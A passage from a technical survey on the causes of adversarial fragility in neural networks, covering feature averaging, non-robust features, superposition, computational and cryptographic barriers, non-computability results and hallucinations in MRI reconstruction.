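If the training method causes the fragility, changing the method should help without more data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied almost the same clusters, with perpendicular centres rescaled to length 1, and compared two accurate classifiers. The first uses the average direction of the positive clusters and the average direction of the negative ones. The second uses each cluster's own direction. With K clusters, a change slightly longer than 1/√K (0.1 for 100 clusters) is enough to fool the first classifier, while the second withstands nearly any change shorter than 0.71. No classifier can do better than about 0.71, because the centres are only 1.41 apart.

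Which of these a network learns depends on what happens early in training. When the starting weights are very small, neurons first change direction and only later grow. With ReLU, every positive example that activates a positive neuron pulls on it equally strongly, so the neuron turns towards the average of these examples. Min and Vidal replaced ReLU with a version that raises its output to a power p and rescales it. This multiplies each example's pull by a factor proportional to the cosine of its angle with the neuron, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with one cluster and 0.4 with another. With ReLU (p = 1), the clusters pull equally. With p = 3, the nearer cluster pulls four times as strongly, and its advantage grows as the neuron turns towards it.

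Min and Vidal proved part of this for the early phase of training, on a dataset that contains only the exact cluster centres. They conjectured that training ends at the robust classifier. In a test with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 1 ended up close to the averaging classifier, while those with p = 3 learned all ten directions and were much more robust. When networks were trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits, larger p also improved robustness and slightly raised ordinary accuracy, although the neurons didn't learn individual digits.

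*Feature Averaging* (2024) also proves that gradient descent tends to give each hidden neuron a weighted average of the useful features, and argues that this averaging is a key cause of fragility in deep networks. The evidence is weaker for deep networks than for shallow ones, because the proofs rely on nearly perpendicular clusters and classes of photographs are much less neatly arranged.

### Training on images with apparently wrong labels

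In the explanations so far, a fragile network is a poor choice among the networks that fit the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019) that fragility can also come from learning the data well. They call a pattern in the input a *feature* if it correlates with the label, and a *non-robust feature* if a small change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. People may not notice such patterns, but training a network only to predict labels encourages it to use them.

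They tested this with an unusual training set:

1. Take a training image, such as a photograph of a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on only these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

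The label is chosen at random, so the visible animal gives no information about it. If the new network can still recognize real cats, it must have learned to do so from the small changes, which therefore contain patterns that real photographs of cats share.

In a stricter version, the new label is always the next class in a fixed list. The visible content then predicts the label perfectly during training, but a network that relies on it will be wrong on every real photograph. A third version changes each image until a standard network's internal description of it resembles that of an image from another class. Crawford and colleagues repeated all three experiments on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%:

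| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 94.1% |
| Altered to match another image's internal description | 81.5% |
| Altered towards a random class | 62.0% |
| Altered towards the next class | 33.4% |

These are striking results for networks whose training images nearly all look mislabelled. The 33.4% is especially hard to explain without non-robust features, since the visible content pointed to the wrong answer. (The information about real cats comes from the standard network that guided the changes, which had learned from correctly labelled photographs.)

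### Evidence against a purely feature-based account

Some adversarial examples don't contain such features. Preetum Nakkiran showed this in a 2019 response to the original paper by building examples that fool one network but not others trained the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated his experiment, networks trained on these examples learned practically nothing about real photographs from the changes, reaching only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the next-class labels.

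These "adversarial bugs" make up most successful attacks on a standard network at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues counted an attack as a bug if it hardly affected four other networks, and measured shares of 39.6% at 3/255 and 14.5% at 5/255. Shared features therefore account for nearly all successful attacks at 8/255, the size that most robustness tests on CIFAR-10 use. Attacks on an adversarially trained network succeed much less often at that size, but bugs still made up 36.6% of the successful ones, and their share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

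A further experiment limits how much of the fragility we can attribute to the dataset. If non-robust features in the images cause the fragility, removing them should make standard training robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" dataset by matching images to the internal representations of an adversarially trained network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network given standard training on this dataset was 42.2% accurate under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on ordinary images. But at 8/255 its accuracy was only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

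Crawford and colleagues found that, at 8/255, over 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the "robust" dataset again used features that other networks shared. Standard training had apparently built new non-robust features out of the supposedly robust images. A feature depends on both the image and how a network processes it, so cleaning the data can't guarantee which features a network will use. This explanation differs from others' suggestion that robust features might not be enough to protect a network against some separate weakness.

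Non-robust features predict the label, like the easily reversed coordinate in the earlier Gaussian example, so more samples from the same distribution would not remove them. Adversarial bugs may be different, since they vary between networks trained on the same images, and more images might resolve some of the disagreements between those networks.

### Features that share directions

The way a network stores features may add to its fragility. A layer with n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of many others. This causes few problems if only a few features are present at a time, but an adversary can change many at once.

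A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the layer stores m features, each along a direction of length 1, and the next layer measures a feature by projecting onto its direction. If an adversary changes the strengths of the m features by a total straight-line amount ε, the measurement can move by ε times the square root of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_j$$

where θⱼ is the angle between the measured feature's direction and that of feature j. With perpendicular directions, the sum is 1. When m exceeds n, the sum must average at least m/n over the features, because m directions can't all avoid one another in n dimensions. With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, the adversary's effect on a typical measurement is therefore at least √10, or about 3.2, times as large as without overlap. Most of it comes from small changes to features that have nothing to do with the one measured.

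More samples would not add dimensions to the layer. They might even increase the overlap if they revealed more features worth storing, whereas a wider layer could reduce it. But the model leaves out the nonlinear steps that real networks could use to filter out weak interference, and it assumes that the adversary can change every feature independently. To find out how much of an image classifier's fragility comes from overlap, we would need to know which features it stores and in which directions.

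## Stable networks that exist but that algorithms cannot find

Gradient training fails to find a robust network for the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, but copying the label of the nearest training example would give a robust classifier. For some other tasks, a robust classifier exists but no practical method can find it, for three possible reasons.

An algorithm may fail because the samples don't determine the answer, as in the 2022 theorem, where the target can have a peak between samples. The samples may also determine the answer, but calculating it may take too long. For example, the product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on today's computers. Finally, calculating the answer may be impossible because the data are approximate. For example, if someone reads out the decimals of a number one at a time and every one so far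 has been 0, we can't tell whether the number is exactly zero, however long we have listened.

More samples, if there are enough of them, make up for missing information. Their effect on the other barriers is quite different.

### Enough samples but too much computation

In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue that the obstacle is computation rather than data.

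Their argument about data starts from a finite list F of candidate classifiers, at least one of which has a robust error of at most δ. RERM then finds a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + δ′ from on the order of

$$n = \frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\ln|F|$$

samples. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and δ = δ′ = 1%, this is about 140,000 samples, ignoring a constant. As in the earlier argument about average error, only the logarithm of the number of candidates matters. But nobody could test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one, so the learner needs a shortcut, and some tasks may not have one.

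Bubeck and colleagues extend the bound to data that a neural network could have generated. The logarithm in the bound then becomes roughly the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, times a smaller logarithm. For a generator with 10 million weights, 20 layers of up to 1,000 neurons and weights up to 1, that gives about half a trillion samples, again ignoring constants. So by "relatively few" they mean few compared with an exponential number.

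### Classes that differ in unknown directions

They then construct a task with no apparent shortcut. It uses two distributions of numbers that both match the moments of a normal distribution (mean, variance and so on) up to some order, but cluster around different points. They pick k perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space and keep them secret. One class follows the first distribution along each secret direction, and the other follows the second. Both classes are normal noise in all other directions.

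Anyone who knows the k directions can classify robustly by checking which clusters an input's values fall into. On the order of d samples contain enough information to find the directions, but the search is difficult. Bubeck and colleagues analyse it for algorithms that use the data only through averages. In this *statistical query* model, the learner chooses any function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average up to a small error. The model covers gradient descent because each gradient is an average over examples.

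Because the two classes share so many statistics, almost any such average looks the same for both unless the query matches the secret directions. There are exponentially many possible sets of directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query can test only a tiny share of them, so the learner needs exponentially many queries even if the errors in the answers are extremely small.

Ordinary learning is just as hard so far, so Bubeck and colleagues make it easy by adding one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this coordinate, but an adversary who can move the input by more than ρ can erase the difference. The earlier example with 2¹⁰⁰ coin tosses also had such a fragile coordinate, but the samples in that example didn't determine the robust answer, as they do here. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 coordinates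 the robust classifier withstands changes of up to about 3% of a typical input's length.

The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual samples, such as nearest-neighbour. Bubeck and colleagues expect those to fail too, but could not prove it.

### A task based on cryptography

No efficient algorithm can solve their other task if an unproven assumption holds. The task first appeared in a short companion paper by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. A *pseudo-random generator* stretches a short random string of bits, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one.

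Suppose one class consists of random 1,000-bit strings, and the other of 1,000-bit strings generated from 500-bit seeds. At most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings can be generated, so a random string has less than a one-in-two-billion chance of being within 100 changed bits of any of them. A rule that labels a string "generated" if it is within 50 changed bits of a generated one therefore withstands 50 changed bits in either class. But no efficient algorithm can apply this rule, or even do noticeably better than guessing at telling the classes apart.

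This example shows that a robust classifier can exist and still be useless. To construct a case where the robust classifier runs quickly once someone has it, Bubeck and colleagues use a generator whose secret key is a pair of large primes. No efficient algorithm can recognize the generated strings without knowing the primes, if the *quadratic residuosity assumption* holds, but anyone who knows them can do so quickly. Roughly, the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers are squares in arithmetic modulo the product of the two primes. It would be false if there were a fast way to factor large numbers. The number of samples needed to determine the key is only on the order of the key's length in bits.

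Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan pointed out a flaw in the original construction. Each input included the seed, which an adversary could alter so that even someone with the key might not recognize the string. They fixed this by protecting the strings with an error-correcting code.

When computation is the barrier, more samples don't help once there are enough to determine the answer. In the cryptographic task, an efficient learner stays close to guessing however many samples it has time to read. Montasser's lower bound on the number of RERM runs is another example of a computational barrier. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does far better than guessing, and extra images have helped it. Photographs are therefore not as hard as the cryptographic task, though closing the remaining gap to human performance might still take a great deal of computation. For Bubeck and colleagues, the most important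 open question is whether robust learning is also hard for natural data.

### Answers that approximate data cannot settle

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, turn to problems that no algorithm can solve accurately, even with unlimited time. Their problems come from image reconstruction, where there are fewer equations than unknowns and one looks for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Two unknowns are enough to see the difficulty:

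$$\text{minimize } |x_1|+|x_2| \quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1$$

If a₁ is larger than a₂, the solution is (1/a₁, 0). If a₂ is larger, it is (0, 1/a₂). If they are equal, both of these are solutions, and so is every point between them. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both exactly 1, and an algorithm can read them to any number of digits. It has to stop reading eventually and give an answer. But the digits it has read would be the same if a₁ or a₂ were larger by a tiny amount, and then the solution would be very close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). Any single answer is wrong by about 1/2 or more in one of these cases, and an algorithm that tosses a coin to choose between them is right only half the time.

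If we replace the 1 on the right-hand side with 0.006, all the solutions shrink in proportion. Answering (0, 0) is then always correct to two digits, meaning within 0.01, but no algorithm can guarantee three digits, because none can guarantee an error below about 0.003.

Colbrook and colleagues prove a more elaborate version. For any whole numbers K > 2 and L, there is a class of problems, well-behaved by the usual measures of numerical sensitivity, for which accurate networks exist but the following limits hold:

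1. No algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute a network that is correct to K digits with a probability above 1/2.
2. Some algorithm computes a network that is correct to K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training data.
3. Some algorithm computes a network that is correct to K − 2 digits from at most L training data.

The training data here are approximations of increasing precision, so the effect of more data depends on the accuracy we ask for. For K − 2 digits, a fixed amount of data is enough. For K − 1 digits, more data help, but we can't say in advance how much we need. For K digits, no amount is enough.

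In an experiment with K = 1, 3 and 6, two kinds of network had errors of up to 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003 respectively, each too large for K digits of accuracy. For large K, however, the errors are much too small to matter in a picture. The theorem is a serious obstacle only where the jump between possible solutions is large.

*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related result, that no algorithm can always compute the best weights for a certain shallow network. The paper notes that an algorithm might still approximate the function the network computes. A learner doesn't need the best weights if others work nearly as well.

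### Classifiers of a fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) make a much broader claim about classifiers in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. According to their abstract, any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture for classification yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist.

The theorem itself is narrower. It concerns a particular family of yes-or-no labelling rules for inputs with at least two coordinates. For each of these rules and every attack size ε, however small, there are distributions of inputs that cause trouble for every ReLU architecture. Let N₁, N₂ and so on up to N_(L−1) be the widths of the hidden layers. Choose a failure probability p and a whole number q, and draw r training points and s validation points, with

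$$r+s \;\ge\; C\,\max\Big\{p^{-3},\; \big[q\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}$$

where C is an unspecified constant. Then, with a probability above 1 − p, all of the following are true:

1. Some network of this architecture labels every training and validation point correctly.
2. For every network of this architecture, however anyone trained it, there are at least q of these points at which one and the same change, smaller than ε and affecting at most two coordinates, makes the output wrong.
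3. Some other ReLU network labels all the points correctly, along with everything within a certain small distance of them.

The second statement covers every network of the given architecture, so a better training algorithm would not help. The stable network exists, but it is larger than the architecture allows. "Fixed" means that the network's size doesn't grow with the amount of data. If we enlarge the network until the inequality fails, the theorem no longer applies. The barrier is therefore limited expressive power, because the algorithm searches among networks that are too small.

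### Alternating labels on a line

The proof places the inputs along a line, at positions roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A second coordinate is 0 for one label and a tiny number δ for the other. A small network can multiply this coordinate by 1/δ and get every label right. Like the extra coordinate that Bubeck and colleagues add, the second coordinate fully determines the label, but a very small change to the input can erase it.

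Once an adversary has erased the fragile coordinate, the network has to follow the alternating labels along the line. A network with one hidden layer of nine neurons has at most ten straight pieces along the line, because each neuron switches on or off at most once. If there are 30 points, at least one piece contains three consecutive points, with labels such as 1, 0, 1. A straight line can't go from high to low and back to high, so the network gets at least one of the three wrong. Deeper networks can have more pieces, but the product in the inequality still limits their number. With enough extra neurons, a network can follow all the labels using only the first coordinate and ignore the fragile one.

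In this setting, more data make matters worse, because additional points add alternations while the number of pieces stays the same. Bastounis and colleagues emphasize that the network can then fail right next to its training inputs. The fourth premise, that too few samples make networks unstable, would lead us to expect more data to help.

### How closely the hard cases resemble real data

The theorem seems to explain little about real image classifiers, which fail near almost every image, because it guarantees so few unstable points. If we set C to 1, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs about a million points before the theorem guarantees a single unstable point. With a billion points, it guarantees 98. With ten hidden layers of the same width, it guarantees none until there are about 10³⁰ points.

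The stable network is also only very weakly stable. For the million points and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem guarantees that it withstands changes of about 10⁻³², far smaller than any change in a digital image. The guarantee is this small because points with opposite labels crowd together near zero. In the image collections that Yang and colleagues measured, images with different labels are much farther apart.

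The hard rules in the proof by Bastounis and colleagues are all copies of one alternating pattern, stretched by a factor between 1/2 and 1. They point out that there are uncountably many hard rules, but this follows from there being uncountably many numbers in that range, so it doesn't show that such rules are common.

The proof does describe one mechanism that experiments support. Its second coordinate is a non-robust feature like those that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training must reduce accuracy if it increases stability. This holds for their examples, but in experiments by Carmon and colleagues, extra training images raised accuracy both with and without an attack.

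A second theorem uses the same points to show a limit on algorithms. A small network can fit all the labels if δ is positive, but if δ is exactly zero, every network of that size is wrong by at least 1/2 somewhere. An algorithm that reads finitely many digits of the inputs can't always tell whether δ is positive or zero. So for every architecture, every randomized algorithm and every p below 1/2, there are training sets for which a nearly optimal network exists but the algorithm, with probability above p, fails even to compute that network's outputs on the training points to within almost 1/4. The theorem assumes that the true inputs have unlimited digits, so a learner that only has to fit the rounded numbers in a stored dataset doesn't face this problem.

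### Invented details in medical images

Medical image reconstruction can run into several of these barriers. An MRI scanner records measurements y = Ax, where x is the image and A describes the scanner. Each measurement is a weighted sum over the whole image. Taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster, but *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that they then generally don't determine the image, even without noise. The reconstruction method has to fill in the rest from assumptions about what images look like, and a neural network learns those assumptions from examples.

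If it relies on them too heavily, it can produce *hallucinations*, which *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* defines as artifacts that come from the learned part of the method rather than the measurements. They can look entirely realistic. Colbrook and colleagues report that some networks in a 2019 competition for fast MRI scored well on standard measures of image quality but missed small abnormalities.

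Antun and colleagues (2020) tested how easily such networks fail. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* reports that almost undetectable changes to the measurements could cause severe artifacts in the reconstructed image. The networks could also miss small structures such as tumours.

There is a simple reason why an accurate network may have to be unstable. Suppose that two images x and x′ differ only by a small tumour, which the scanner barely records. If a network Ψ reconstructs both to within an error of η, then

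$$\frac{\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|}{\|Ax-Ax'\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\|A(x-x')\|}$$

If the tumour has size 1, its trace in the measurements has size 0.001, and η is 0.1, the network must magnify some differences by a factor of at least 800. A disturbance of size 0.001 can then turn the measurements of a healthy patient into those of a patient with a tumour, and the network's output will show the tumour. Colbrook and colleagues give this argument, drawing on *The Troublesome Kernel* by Gottschling and colleagues. The *kernel* is the set of images for which every measurement is zero, and the instability comes from differences that lie close to it.

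The argument applies to any reconstruction method. More training images would not remove the problem if both images are plausible, because the two would still produce nearly the same measurements. The extra training images might make it worse by training the network to reconstruct both accurately. More measurements per scan would help. Consistent with this, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that the risk of hallucination rises as the number of measurements falls.

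Other experiments have been more favourable to networks. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) searched for the most damaging changes to the measurements, including those of real MRI scans, and found that standard networks were resilient compared with a classical method with proven robustness. The cardiac MRI review also describes work by Darestani and colleagues, who found that traditional methods are sensitive to small changes too and that networks may even be more robust.

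These results don't contradict the inequality, since a network can be stable if it doesn't recover details that the scanner barely records. But it may miss something important. Colbrook and colleagues show a network trained on pictures of ellipses that is fairly stable but almost completely removes a detail unlike anything in its training set.

They also prove that networks can be both accurate and stable if the images have only a few large components at each level of detail and the measurements are chosen so that no difference between two such images is nearly invisible to the scanner. An algorithm can then build such a network from the steps of an optimization method. The network's error shrinks exponentially as the number of layers grows, down to a level set by the noise and by how far the image departs from the assumptions. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) cites this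 as a case where an accurate and stable network is obtainable, although training one remains difficult in general. The guarantee depends on the assumption about the images, so a tumour that doesn't fit it could still be missing from the reconstruction.
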